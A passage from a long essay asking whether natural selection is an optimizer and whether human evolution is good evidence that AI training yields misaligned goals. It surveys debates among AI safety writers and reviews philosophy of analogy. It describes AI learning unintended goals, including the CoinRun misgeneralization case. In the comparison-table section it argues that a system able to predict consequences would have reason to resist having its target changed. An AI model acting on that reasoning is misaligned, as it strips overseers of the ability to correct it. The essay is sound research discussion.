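Third, selection has no constant direction. Fowler compared an ordinary optimizer to a ball that rolls down a hill with a lot of friction and ends up at the bottom of some valley. He compared evolution to a ball in a looped theme-park river, where underwater fans keep the water moving. The ball seems to be going downhill at each point, but it comes back to where it started. His example was the side-blotched lizard.

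The lizards may be a weaker example than Fowler thought. If Friedman and colleagues are right about the stable mix, the lizard population's path is closer to a spiral that disturbances keep widening than to a closed loop. The lizards also don't lose a trait and then evolve it again from nothing, since both versions of the gene remain in the population. The example of hawks and doves is enough to show Fowler's more general point, that what selection favours depends on the current state of the population.

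Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that none of these differences affects the arguments people make when they compare evolution with AI. He also disputed each one as a reason to deny that evolution optimizes. On the first, he said that some optimization processes have a system in charge and others don't, and that he couldn't see why the difference mattered.

On the second, he gave an example of a program that optimizes without stating its objective. It consists of one line, which repeatedly replaces y with

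y × (1.5 − xy²/2)

If x = 4 and y starts at 0.3, the successive values of y are 0.396, 0.470 and 0.497, which approach 0.5, or 1 divided by the square root of 4. The line is a case of Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations, and it minimizes the difference between x and 1/y². That difference falls from 7.1 to 2.4, then to 0.53 and 0.04, but the program never calculates it. Someone could likewise write the program for the square root of two with only the formula for the slope.

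Suppose one computer trains a network with an explicit loss function, and another makes the same adjustments using a shortcut that skips the loss function. Byrnes saw no reason to call only the first an optimizer, since the same thing happens in both for the same reasons.

On the third, he asked about AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Each time the program improves, so does its opponent, and the best way to play changes. If we say that its objective is always checkmate and only the play that leads there varies, we could equally say that evolution's objective is always fitness and only the traits that lead there vary. AlphaZero did become extremely strong, but Byrnes noted that people learned this by observation and that the method doesn't guarantee it.

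Another commenter described a training method that can cycle. One network produces fake examples and a second learns to spot them. Sometimes the first network settles on a single fake that works until the second memorizes it. The first then switches to another fake, and eventually they return to the original. A different reader thought that selection optimizes locally, even if not globally. When the environment changes slowly enough, the variation within a population works like an estimate of the slope, and some species, such as horseshoe crabs, have stayed near one solution for a very long time. On this view, a changing environment is like a change in the training data.

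Fowler said that Byrnes's reply had made him considerably less confident. He agreed that AlphaZero's training should count as optimization under any reasonable definition, and that a similar method applied to a different game might well get stuck in a loop. He gave up the idea that evolution is different in kind from everything else people call an optimizer.

But he still distinguished evolution from AlphaZero, which contains the rules for checkmate as a set of conditions that someone could find and change. To redirect evolution, one would have to alter the environment, which contains no such set of conditions. This distinction is close to Flint's idea of retargetability, and it seems to be one of degree. A farmer can redirect selection fairly easily by deciding which cows may breed, though in that case the objective is represented in the farmer's head.

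Fowler also remained fairly confident that the words "explicitly represented" in the definition need changing. His main concern had been to show this fault, more than to stop people from comparing AI with evolution. Byrnes guessed that Hubinger and colleagues included the words to exclude rocks, which trivially optimize for being exactly as they are. He suggested requiring only that one can work out the objective fairly directly from how the process works, without running it first. His one-line program meets this requirement because it stops changing y when xy² equals 1, so anyone who knows some algebra can work out what value y is approaching.

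### The verdict under each definition

Under the outcome definition, selection can be a powerful optimizer. Suppose a microbe has ten genes with two equally likely versions each, and selection establishes the better version of all ten. Only one combination in 1,024 is that good, so selection has achieved 10 bits of optimization. For something like an eye, the number of bits would be far larger.

Whether selection optimizes here depends on how we rank populations, though. If we rank them by mean payoff, selection reliably makes the population of doves worse. It does very well if we instead rank populations by how close they are to half hawks and half doves, but we would choose that ranking only because we already knew where the population ends up. We could assign an objective to a brick in the same way. Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI safety, doubts that fitness is definite enough for selection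 to optimize it at all.

The convergence definition needs no ranking, so it applies more easily to the hawks and doves. The target is the half-and-half mix, and the basin is every population that contains some of each. If a storm kills most of the hawks, their share recovers. The microbes also form an optimizing system as long as at least one A survives. The definition doesn't clearly apply to evolution on Earth as a whole, since nobody has identified a small set of states towards which all life is tending.

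| Case | Outcome definition | Convergence definition | Search definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes with fixed fitness | Yes, ranked by mean fitness | Yes | No |
| Hawks spreading among doves | No, ranked by mean payoff | Yes | No |
| Lizards' throat colours | Depends on the ranking | Yes if there is a stable mix, no if they cycle for ever | No |

The search definition excludes all three. Selection resembles search, since many variants arise and the better ones become more common. But the definition also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, and neither a dish of microbes nor a hillside of lizards does. Read strictly, Hubinger and colleagues' definition therefore excludes the process they use as their example of a base optimizer outside machine learning.

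Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipate this in a footnote. They write that evolution is really more complicated, and that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an evocative way to explain their terms and, to some extent, as proof that a process of this kind can produce an optimizer. Their account of neural networks doesn't depend on whether evolution counts as an optimizer, because in machine learning the programmers do write down a base objective.

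Under Byrnes's looser wording, the microbes would count as an optimizer, because we can work out their direction from the two fitnesses. We can also work out where a population of hawks and doves is heading by finding the mix at which their payoffs are equal. This mix is less clearly an objective, since no animal does better there than it would in a population of doves, and the population reaches it only because each hawk briefly gains at its neighbours' expense.

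## From human evolution to misaligned AI: the argument and its critics

Natural selection produced human beings, but few of them spend their lives trying to spread their genes. Many writers on AI treat this as evidence about what training might do to machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors whose traits gave them higher inclusive genetic fitness.
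2. Human beings nevertheless came to want other things, such as sweet food, sex, friendship and art.
3. Acting on these wants used to raise fitness, but in modern conditions it often doesn't. People use contraception, and they sweeten drinks with sucralose, which supplies almost no energy.
4. Training an AI also selects by results. Gradient descent keeps the changes that lower the measured error, and nobody writes a goal into the network.
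5. So an AI may come to want something other than what its makers trained it for, and the difference may show only when its circumstances change.

None of these five steps refers to an optimizer. Many published versions begin with the claim that evolution optimized humans for fitness, which the hawks and doves give us reason to doubt. An objection that refutes only this wording does not refute the five steps. Some writers conclude only that an AI *may* end up with unintended wants, while others think it almost certainly will.

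### How the argument developed

The biological ideas behind this argument predate their use in debates about AI. Before the 1980s, researchers often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. According to a commenter on Nate Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), this was a useful simplification, and only the most naive researchers thought that animal brains represent fitness directly. In the late 1980s, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed instead that an animal carries out many separate adaptations, each dealing with something that used to correlate with fitness, such as food, mates or kin.

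Yudkowsky wrote about this idea in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to scarce calories. We still have it, but now that shops are full of both, it leads many of us to eat badly. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues restated the comparison in terms of base optimizers and mesa-optimizers, though only as a loose analogy.

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky added that human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness long after the start of farming, when a burst of new technology, including contraception, arrived far too quickly for selection to respond. If AI follows the same pattern, it could behave well for a long time while its abilities grow, and then go wrong in many ways at once. Soares called a similar idea the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to work in many new fields but its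 good behaviour doesn't carry over. Similarly, our ape ancestors couldn't reason about fitness and ate because they were hungry, and their descendants didn't start eating for the sake of their genes once they could reason about it.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares invites readers to test the second step on themselves with two hypothetical offers. The first is to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does better whatever the enjoyment did for your ancestors, such as leading them to safe places with plenty of food. The second is to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Most people would refuse both offers, but a fitness maximizer would accept them.

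Soares separates this from a more controversial claim, that if an AI valued goodness only in the way we value fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good. One reply is that many people care a great deal about having children, which is close to caring about fitness. Soares thinks this isn't close enough, because similar goals can require very different actions when pursued to an extreme. He expects most parents would still love their children even if the children moved their minds into computers and left their genes behind.

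*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) devotes a chapter to the argument, "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book argues that just as humans developed a taste for sugar and now like ice cream, which their ancestors never encountered, AI systems will end up with bizarre preferences whatever we train them to prefer. The reviewer considers this argument the crux of the book and finds it barely justified. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains more generally that many of the book's examples don't quite make sense. The comparison is still popular, and a 2026 tutorial on deep learning for physicists teaches it.

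Sucralose is one of the weaker examples. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that in a rich country our taste for energy-dense food makes many people obese, which harms their health and fertility. A sweetener without calories reduces that harm, so it probably brings us closer to what selection favoured. Someone studying our ancestors would still have had trouble predicting that we would invent it, which may be enough for the book's argument. But contraception is much better evidence that our wants have diverged from our fitness.

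### Whether selection had a target to miss

Kaj Sotala argues that even contraception doesn't show what people think it shows. His 2023 essay, which has the alternative title *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, begins with somebody who breeds moths because they like light ones. One gene controls the colour, and it has a light version and a dark version. Out of 100 moths, 36 have two light versions, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark versions. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If every moth that breeds passes on 100 copies, then

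- light version: 120 copies become 5,400, so its fitness is 45
- dark version: 80 copies become 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5

The light version's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the two fitness values measure how strongly, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was optimizing the moths for fitness. Sotala observes that the arithmetic is the same if birds determine which moths survive.

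In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. When factories blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became common because birds couldn't see them as easily, and when the air became cleaner, light moths became common again. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors, together with an antidote. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that stop making it do better. Making the antidote then wastes energy too, and once no bacteria have it, making the toxin gives bacteria an advantage again.

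Sotala concludes that selection never shaped humans for any single thing. It gave us many wants, including a wish for children, and a complicated way of weighing them. People limited their families long before modern contraception, often by infanticide. During one field study among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to have small families because children are a burden to them for years, while farmers can put children to work and have more. On this view, a modern couple who stop at one child may be weighing the same wants in the same way as a forager couple did. Most people still want children. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, 22 per cent neither had children nor wanted any.

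If so, the human case might even be encouraging. Selection for caring about offspring did produce people who care about their children, and people have kept caring as they became more capable. Developers who train an AI consistently for one thing might get an AI that pursues it more reliably than we pursue any one of our wants.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, accepts most of these facts but doesn't think they help. Like Byrnes, he points out that when a program learns by playing against itself, the tactics that win keep changing while the objective stays the same. He also thinks the city moths differ from the breeder's moths, because a breeder decides which moths reproduce by choosing a colour. In the wild, light moths become common only when they survive and reproduce better, so it is reasonable to say that survival and reproduction are closer to the target than any colour is. Another commenter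 makes the same point about animals that move from a cold place to a warm one. Selection favours first long fur and then short fur, but the whole time it favours the rule "long fur if it's cold, short fur if it's warm".

Gao says the argument is that the wants humans already had now have different consequences, not that humans suddenly acquired new ones. This led Sotala to distinguish a weak version of the argument, which he accepts, from a strong one, which he rejects. In the weak version, a want continues to operate even when it no longer serves whatever made it common, so we have no particular reason to expect an AI to keep doing what its makers intended when its circumstances change. In the strong version, the human record gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from its training that we would hardly recognize it.

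Gao thinks the weak version is enough, because some wants are very abstract. People have to work out how to act on curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, and their answers can change abruptly. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then within a few generations people wiped out smallpox. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have fully understood this, since they hated disease too, and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. If an AI's wants carried over to new conditions that well, we would generally be happy with the result.

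The strong version of the argument depends on evolution being an optimizer, as Sotala says, because we can't measure how far humans have strayed unless selection had a fairly constant objective for them to stray from. The weak version doesn't, because it requires only that certain wants spread for one reason and now have other effects. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* raises a related difficulty for the strong version. Evolution also produced bacteria and trees, and if we count all living things, humans are a small part of what it produced.

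Soares grants that natural selection "isn't really an optimizer" and that it makes no sense to ask what it would have "wanted" from us. He doesn't find this reassuring, because human wishes aren't very coherent either. A powerful AI might find that there is no clear fact about what its makers wanted from it, and might not care if there were. This is a fair warning about vague instructions, but it gives up the main advantage of the strong version of the argument, in which human history seemed to provide an example of failure that had been measured.

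### Whether humans are a success

Jacob Cannell, unlike Sotala, accepts that evolution has a score and says that humans did extremely well by it. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he counts copies of the genes that define our species. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. Individual people's views about their genes don't affect his argument, because the score is for the species. He adds that if intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants.

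Several commenters objected that selection doesn't favour a larger total. It favours genes that become more common *relative* to their alternatives. One of them described a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms the whole species. To put numbers on this, suppose a fraction p of the population carries the gene, and the average numbers of offspring are

- without the gene: 1.1 − 0.3p
- with the gene: 1.15 − 0.3p

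Carriers always have 0.05 more offspring than everyone else, so the gene spreads until everybody has it, even if the species dies out as a result. The population grows by 10 per cent a generation when the gene is rare and shrinks by 15 per cent once everybody has it.

Cannell thought relative frequency was an absurd measure of success, because a gene that reduced a species from a million animals to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. He also argued that groups with such genes lose out to other groups. His critics answered that selection between groups is far weaker than selection within them. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* continues the disagreement as a dialogue.

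There are more possible scores than these two. In a discussion of Cannell's argument, Steven Byrnes pointed out that the history of life so far is equally consistent with an objective of making more DNA molecules and one of making more copies of the same information in any form, including a simulation. If people move their minds into computers, they will have failed by the first objective and perhaps done very well by the second. This is the same problem as in the maze where every door was red. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues for the second kind of objective, on the grounds that selection spreads traits rather than molecules. An animal could easily make more DNA by keeping a few spare copies of its genome in every cell, but this would lower its fitness. If that is right, parents can accept their children giving up DNA without ignoring fitness, contrary to what Soares's example suggests.

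Cannell's objection depends more than any other on evolution being an optimizer, because it requires a score by which humans succeeded. Cannell treats evolution as an optimizer under the outcome definition, and the conclusion changes with how outcomes are ranked. Critics who reply that humans are a failure by relative frequency depend on a ranking just as much.

In an exchange that avoids this dispute, a reader asked Cannell whether it would count as success if a single superintelligent AI cared about human welfare only as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. Cannell said no, because the risk of disaster would be fairly high. He expects many AIs that each slightly favor human interests, and whose other goals conflict and cancel out. His optimism therefore depends less on how human evolution turned out than on how many powerful AIs there will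 be and whether their faults are independent. AIs that companies train by similar methods might well have the same faults.

### What selection adjusts

Quintin Pope thinks the comparison fails for a different reason: selection never acted directly on what people learn. It acted on genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Selection takes one small step in the same time. In most species, what an animal has learned is lost when it dies.

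Humans got around this through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns reaches the next, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. He thinks this is enough to explain the sudden jump in human abilities. AI developers have no similar gain available, because they already use most of their computing power to train the network itself and comparatively little to choose between ways of training it.

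The same distinction weakens the third step of the argument. Pope argues that because a child born today starts learning from scratch in the modern world, ancestral and modern humans are like two separate training runs of the same system on different data, rather than one system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world. It isn't surprising, then, that they behave differently. The worry about AI is instead about one trained system that meets new conditions. Pope thinks we can learn more about that from how people form their values within a lifetime, which is also where he and Turner suggest looking for an explanation of human kindness.

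The comparison to separate training runs doesn't fit people whose environment changed during their lifetimes. Many women were already adults when the contraceptive pill became available, and some started using it within a few years. They had formed most of their desires before then, and acted on them in the new conditions. Pope could answer that adults keep learning, but an AI may also keep learning after its release.

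Another reply is that Pope focuses on how closely selection controlled us, when the question was how well our wants carry over to new surroundings. Humans in very unusual surroundings don't act as though they had evolved there, however they acquired their wants. But this reply supports only general caution, because it doesn't show whether adjusting a network's parameters directly would produce wants that carry over better or worse than ours did.

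Pope allows that AI could still improve very quickly, either because AIs help with AI research or because they seek out new training data. He expects smaller jumps than the human one and more opportunity to experiment along the way. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left* objects that, in Pope's account, humans made their jump through exactly these mechanisms. Another reader asked whether the account still holds for models that reason at length before they answer, since training shapes how these models think and much of what they achieve then comes from that thinking, which gives them two levels of their own.

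Pope calls evolution an "outer optimizer", but his objection doesn't depend on that description. He could say instead that selection changes genes, which build a learning system, whereas training changes the learned system itself. This difference would be just as large if selection had no objective.

### Dogs, tigers and English

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that natural selection is somewhat like AI training but thinks animal breeding is a closer parallel, because developers shape an AI deliberately. If humans had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour we see in people today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

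A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, answered with an analogy to the colour of tigers. Tigers look bright orange to humans, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection made tigers hard for deer to see without changing how visible they are to us. The staff member expects AI to respond in the same way to the pressures that developers know how to apply, and thinks it may turn out very strange in respects that nobody checks. Even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal and know what they want, produced pugs that have trouble breathing. Neural networks are much less familiar than dogs, so they can surprise us in more ways.

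This reply implies that many different systems could pass the same tests. A critic who also thinks that advanced AI is extremely dangerous objected that training is more likely to produce some of them than others. A good deal of theory and evidence indicates that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, which is one explanation for why networks do well on examples they haven't seen. Developers can also give a network billions of examples of what they want, which no breeder can do. Training has produced language models that write fluent English, though nobody could breed a dog to speak it. The critic concluded that the real difficulty is knowing which examples would lead to the behaviour we want. The staff member agreed that the preference for simple solutions matters but doubted that it is strong enough to remove the problem.

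In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the optimist objects that her opponent has ruled out in principle that we could train a system to do something and have it do that, although people who train networks see this happen all the time. However, success at a narrow task is limited evidence about a system's goals. The program that learned to find red doors also did what its makers had trained it to do until the doors changed colour.

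Another defender of the evolution argument thinks the comparison to breeding leaves out the most important part, which is that humans went from having few options to being able to remake their surroundings. An AI that went from answering questions to running its own technology would go through a similar change. On this view, we can't test beforehand how the AI would then behave. Giving it power gradually would tell us little, just as a ruler learns little about a general's loyalty by lending him one battalion at a time, and no test could convince the AI that it really had that much power.

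Christiano's comparison works whether or not evolution is an optimizer. If anything, doubts about whether evolution is an optimizer strengthen the comparison. A breeder has an objective in mind and compares animals by it, so the breeder is an optimizer even under the search definition, which excludes natural selection. The tiger example doesn't depend on evolution being an optimizer either, because it illustrates a side effect, and a process can have side effects without having an objective.

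### How much the analogy has to prove

The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, finds the evolution analogy acceptable for introducing newcomers to how training works, or for showing that we don't automatically get what we trained for in new conditions. He thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment is, because developers will try to make AIs that behave as intended in unfamiliar surroundings, and natural selection did not involve any comparable effort. Developers can observe an AI in many environments, including ones they design to make it fail, and can shape an individual mind throughout training instead of picking among random genomes. They can also look inside it to some extent, and train it against a desire for power, which natural selection often favored.

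Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had the structure of the book's argument wrong. In Gillen's reconstruction, the analogy supports only an early step, which is that the link between training and the resulting wants is complicated and that we understand it poorly. From this it follows that fools shouldn't attempt to build such an AI. The book needs more premises to conclude that nobody should:

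- Some of the complications are difficult to notice.
- Some are difficult to fix.
- Some appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, corrected itself or built other AIs.

On this reading, MacAskill's points about testing and inspection are objections to the added premises, not to the analogy. Gillen thinks these objections fail because current methods haven't prevented the odd behaviour that the book describes in existing AI systems. He also says that MacAskill ignores the complications that appear late.

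A critic of Gillen's doubted that many readers would understand the book this way. Gillen limits the early step to a single training run, without humans pausing to check the results and make adjustments, and the critic couldn't recall the book making that distinction. If the analogy concerns only such a run, the book has to explain how the lesson applies to real development, where people check and adjust all the time. Gillen conceded that he didn't remember it doing so either, but thought general readers could fill the gap if they already accepted that odd goals are hard to detect and that patches often fail in new situations.

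Gillen's version of the argument is easier to defend, whether or not most readers will find it in the book. It also relies very little on evolution. MacAskill and Gillen could both agree that selection has no objective. MacAskill's main point is that developers try to achieve something and selection doesn't, while Gillen's argument needs only the link between a selection process and the wants it produces to be complicated. They disagree about whether developers can find and fix the complications, and human evolution provides little evidence about that because nobody was looking for them.

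### Evidence from AI systems

Researchers can also study this question directly in AI systems. They trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Evidence like this makes the analogy with human evolution largely unnecessary for the modest conclusion that an AI may learn a goal its makers didn't intend.

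Byrnes sees one remaining use for the human example, which is to show that a system can understand the process that shaped its wants without adopting that process's criterion as a goal. Biologists understand that selection favoured traits that increased their ancestors' inclusive fitness, but most of them don't try to maximize their own. Their example counters the suggestion that the agent in CoinRun was just too stupid to understand that the coin was the point, and that a more intelligent system would work out what its training was for and do that. The argument holds even if selection has no objective, because it requires only that biologists can correctly describe which traits spread and why.

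Pope proposes a way to test part of the stronger conclusion, that an AI will seem safe until it is very capable and then go badly wrong. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as training a model on human judgements of its answers, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Researchers could pick one from each list and check whether the advance makes the technique less effective. Pope predicts some interference that ordinary engineering can fix, but no catastrophic failure, except perhaps for techniques that rely on the details of a network's internal structure. Human researchers made the advances on his list, so even good results would be weak evidence about AI that improves itself.

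So far, neither kind of evidence gives the stronger conclusion much support. Experiments on current AI systems can't show what much more capable ones would do. Human evolution is a single case, and the argument's defenders and critics disagree about whether it was a failure.

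## What the cases share, and how to tell a sound inference from a change of meaning

Each of the three definitions is based on one or two features of an optimizer, but the cases differ in more than those features. The table compares the six cases and gradient descent on seven features, with Stockfish representing chess engines. A "separable pursuer" is something that pursues the target and that we can tell apart from what it acts on.

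| | Improbable results | Recovery from disturbance | Constant target | Target that can be reset | Comparison of alternatives | Prediction of consequences | Separable pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stockfish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | No | Within limits | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
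| Market | Yes | Depends on the traders | No | Within limits | Only by traders | Only by traders | No |
| Natural selection | Yes | Often | Disputed | Within limits | In effect | No | No |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | In effect | One small step ahead | Yes |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The cap is a separate object from the water, but it doesn't pursue anything. A builder will put up a different house if somebody swaps the blueprint, though she may object. Gradient descent usually has a constant target, but the target changes when two networks train against each other.

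Natural selection and gradient descent are both rated "in effect" for comparing alternatives, but for different reasons. Natural selection tries out many variants at once without scoring them, while gradient descent has a score but doesn't try out the alternatives. When the program for the square root of two moves its estimate from 1 to 1.004, it has only calculated the slope at 1, without testing 1.004 against 0.996. The slope implies that the error will fall by about 4 × 0.004 = 0.016, and it actually falls by 0.01597. Hubinger and colleagues reasonably count this as searching through possible parameters, but it is quite different from how Stockfish searches through moves.

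Nearly everyone accepts Stockfish, human beings and gradient descent as optimizers, but no single feature in the table includes all three and excludes every doubtful case. All three produce improbable results, recover from disturbances and have a separable pursuer. But the bottle cap also produces an improbable result, a ball in a valley also recovers from disturbances, and the thermostat also has a separable pursuer. A growing tree has no separable pursuer, even though Flint counts it as an optimizing system.

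We could require both recovery and a separable pursuer. That would include the thermostat along with the three accepted cases, and exclude the cap, the market, natural selection and the ball. Some people might be happy with this, but Hubinger and colleagues would have to give up evolution as their example of a base optimizer and count a thermostat as an optimizer even though it never searches. We still wouldn't know whether any of these systems is dangerous.

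For arguments about AI, it matters more that a case can have one of these features without the others. Natural selection tries alternatives without predicting anything, so it can spread a gene that eventually wipes out the species. A human being predicts consequences but doesn't have a constant target. A thermostat has a target that anyone can reset, which is reassuring because the thermostat can't predict that someone will do so. A system that predicted consequences might foresee that someone was about to change its target, and that its present target would then go unmet. It would then have a reason to prevent the change, even if its target were as easy to reset as the thermostat's.

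Any pattern in the table, such as a tendency for systems with a constant target to predict consequences, could easily come from writers' choice of systems. Seven yes-or-no features allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, but the table has only seven systems, which writers chose because they were familiar or troublesome.

### Generalizing from typical members

People generalize from good examples without waiting for a definition. In 1975 Lance Rips told people that one species of animal had an unfamiliar disease and asked them to estimate how many members of other species had it too. The estimates were higher when the two species were similar, and also when the species with the disease was typical of its category. Rips suggested that people who know little about a property assume it is distributed like the properties they do know about. Robins share a lot with other birds, so whatever is true of robins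 seems likely to be true of other birds.

In 1990 Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, in *Category-based induction*, turned this into a model. They studied arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions, therefore all bears love onions", and proposed that two things make such an argument convincing. One is how similar the first category is to the second. The other is how similar the first category is, on average, to the members of the smallest category that includes both. In the simplest case

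strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × average similarity

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to the first. Suppose α is one half, the similarity of robins to ostriches is 0.2, and the average similarity to birds in general is 0.7 for robins and 0.3 for ostriches. These numbers are invented, but they show how the model works:

- from robins to ostriches: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45
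- from ostriches to robins: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25
- from robins to all birds: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.70

The first two lines reproduce the effect of typicality, since the similarity is the same in both directions. The third implies that people find "robins have it, so all birds do" more convincing than "robins have it, so ostriches do". Osherson and colleagues found that people do judge this way, but this can't be right, because if all birds have the property, ostriches have it too.

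Something similar could easily happen with optimizers. Suppose you learn that chess engines and human beings find ways around obstacles. You may readily accept that optimizers in general do this, and then conclude that natural selection does too, because somebody has called it an optimizer. You would probably have hesitated to go straight from chess engines to natural selection, but the general word "optimizer" makes that weak step look stronger.

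Reasoning from typical members still often works, as long as the property depends on what they share with the rest. People seem to know this and to consider how a property spreads. When they hear that cats have a newly discovered gene, they expect to find it in lions and leopards, but if they hear about a new disease in cats, they may think of mice, since cats could have caught it from something they ate.

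### What has to connect

Philosophers have tried to say when such an inference is justified, mostly by studying arguments from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) argues that an analogy can't be judged simply by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences, because that rule gives some support to absurd arguments. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. In both cases, if one matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, and the counting rule would treat the shared logic as some reason to think that lines of the same length do too.

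Natural selection and gradient descent share a similarity of this kind, since both fit Frank's formula. But lightning striking a dish of microbes fits it too, so fitting the formula isn't enough to show that a process produces creatures with stray goals.

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three stricter requirements. The two things must have observable similarities, those similarities must be causally related to the property being inferred, and the two things must not differ in anything essential to those causes. Most of this has held up well. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, still describes Hesse's book as an important early work in which the causal relations within each domain are central.

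Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, thinks all three requirements are a little too strict. Mathematicians use analogies between things nobody can observe. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its crooked path, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He was right to take the idea seriously, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed metal. Bartha also argues that we can't tell which differences are essential until we know what the analogy is for.

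He replaces these requirements with two conditions:

- **Prior association:** in the familiar case, there is a clear connection between the features we rely on and the property we want to infer.
- **Potential for generalization:** there is reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would break it.

One of his examples comes from geometry. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so we might guess that among boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. We learn more about whether the guess is right by asking why the result holds for rectangles than by comparing rectangles with boxes in general. A rectangle's length and width have a fixed sum, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. For a box with sides a, b and c, the areas ab, bc and ca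 have a fixed sum, and their product is the volume squared. Three numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, which makes the box a cube. The reasoning carries over even though boxes have more corners and faces than rectangles, and an extra dimension.

A similarity can also count against a conclusion, if the shared feature is an obstacle to it. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which might suggest that there is life on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because it is colder. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is better for ancient Mars.

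### Marginal members and borrowed traits

In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander described what he called the worst argument in the world, or the "noncentral fallacy". In his example, somebody wants to build a statue of Martin Luther King, and an opponent objects that King was a criminal. This is true, since King knowingly broke a law against protesting. But we dislike typical criminals because they are greedy and prey on innocent people, and neither was true of King. The opponent has put him in a category and then relied on our feelings about its typical members.

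Alexander was mainly concerned with emotional reactions. *The Central Fallacy* describes the argument more broadly, as implicitly treating a marginal member of a category as if it had characteristics it lacks. This version fits optimizers better. If typical optimizers plan, calling evolution an optimizer makes it easy to talk as if evolution planned.

Alexander notes that people naturally respond to the objection by insisting that King wasn't a criminal. This is a mistake, because he was one by the ordinary definition, and the argument is now about the word "criminal" instead of the statue of King. Disputes about whether evolution is "really" an optimizer can also turn into arguments about a word. One side offers a definition that includes evolution and the other offers one that excludes it, without either side saying anything about neural networks.

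One reader thought that Alexander's complaint proves too much, because every category has central and marginal members, so one could object to almost any general claim. The worry is fair. Penguins are marginal birds, but "birds lay eggs, so penguins lay eggs" is a good argument, while "birds fly, so penguins fly" isn't. The answer in *Defending the Non-Central Fallacy* seems right. A critic has to show both that an argument fits the pattern and that it stops being convincing once it is written out in that form.

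The noncentral fallacy and equivocation are often two descriptions of the same mistake, even though the critic of the statue uses "criminal" in one sense throughout. One example is the argument that typical goal-directed systems resist being switched off, and a thermostat is goal-directed, so it will resist too. If "goal-directed" has the same broad meaning throughout, the first premise is true only of typical cases, and the thermostat isn't one. If the first premise uses a narrower meaning that covers only systems that resist, the term changes meaning in the second premise. Either way, we need to know why the typical systems resist before we can tell whether a thermostat would.

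### Which differences count

The opposite mistake is to reject an analogy merely because its two sides differ. Steven Byrnes, who defended the comparison between evolution and AI training, calls this "analogy-target policing". He points out that evolution started billions of years before machine learning, is responsible for our toenails, and can't be sped up with graphics processors. These differences don't affect any argument that people make with the comparison.

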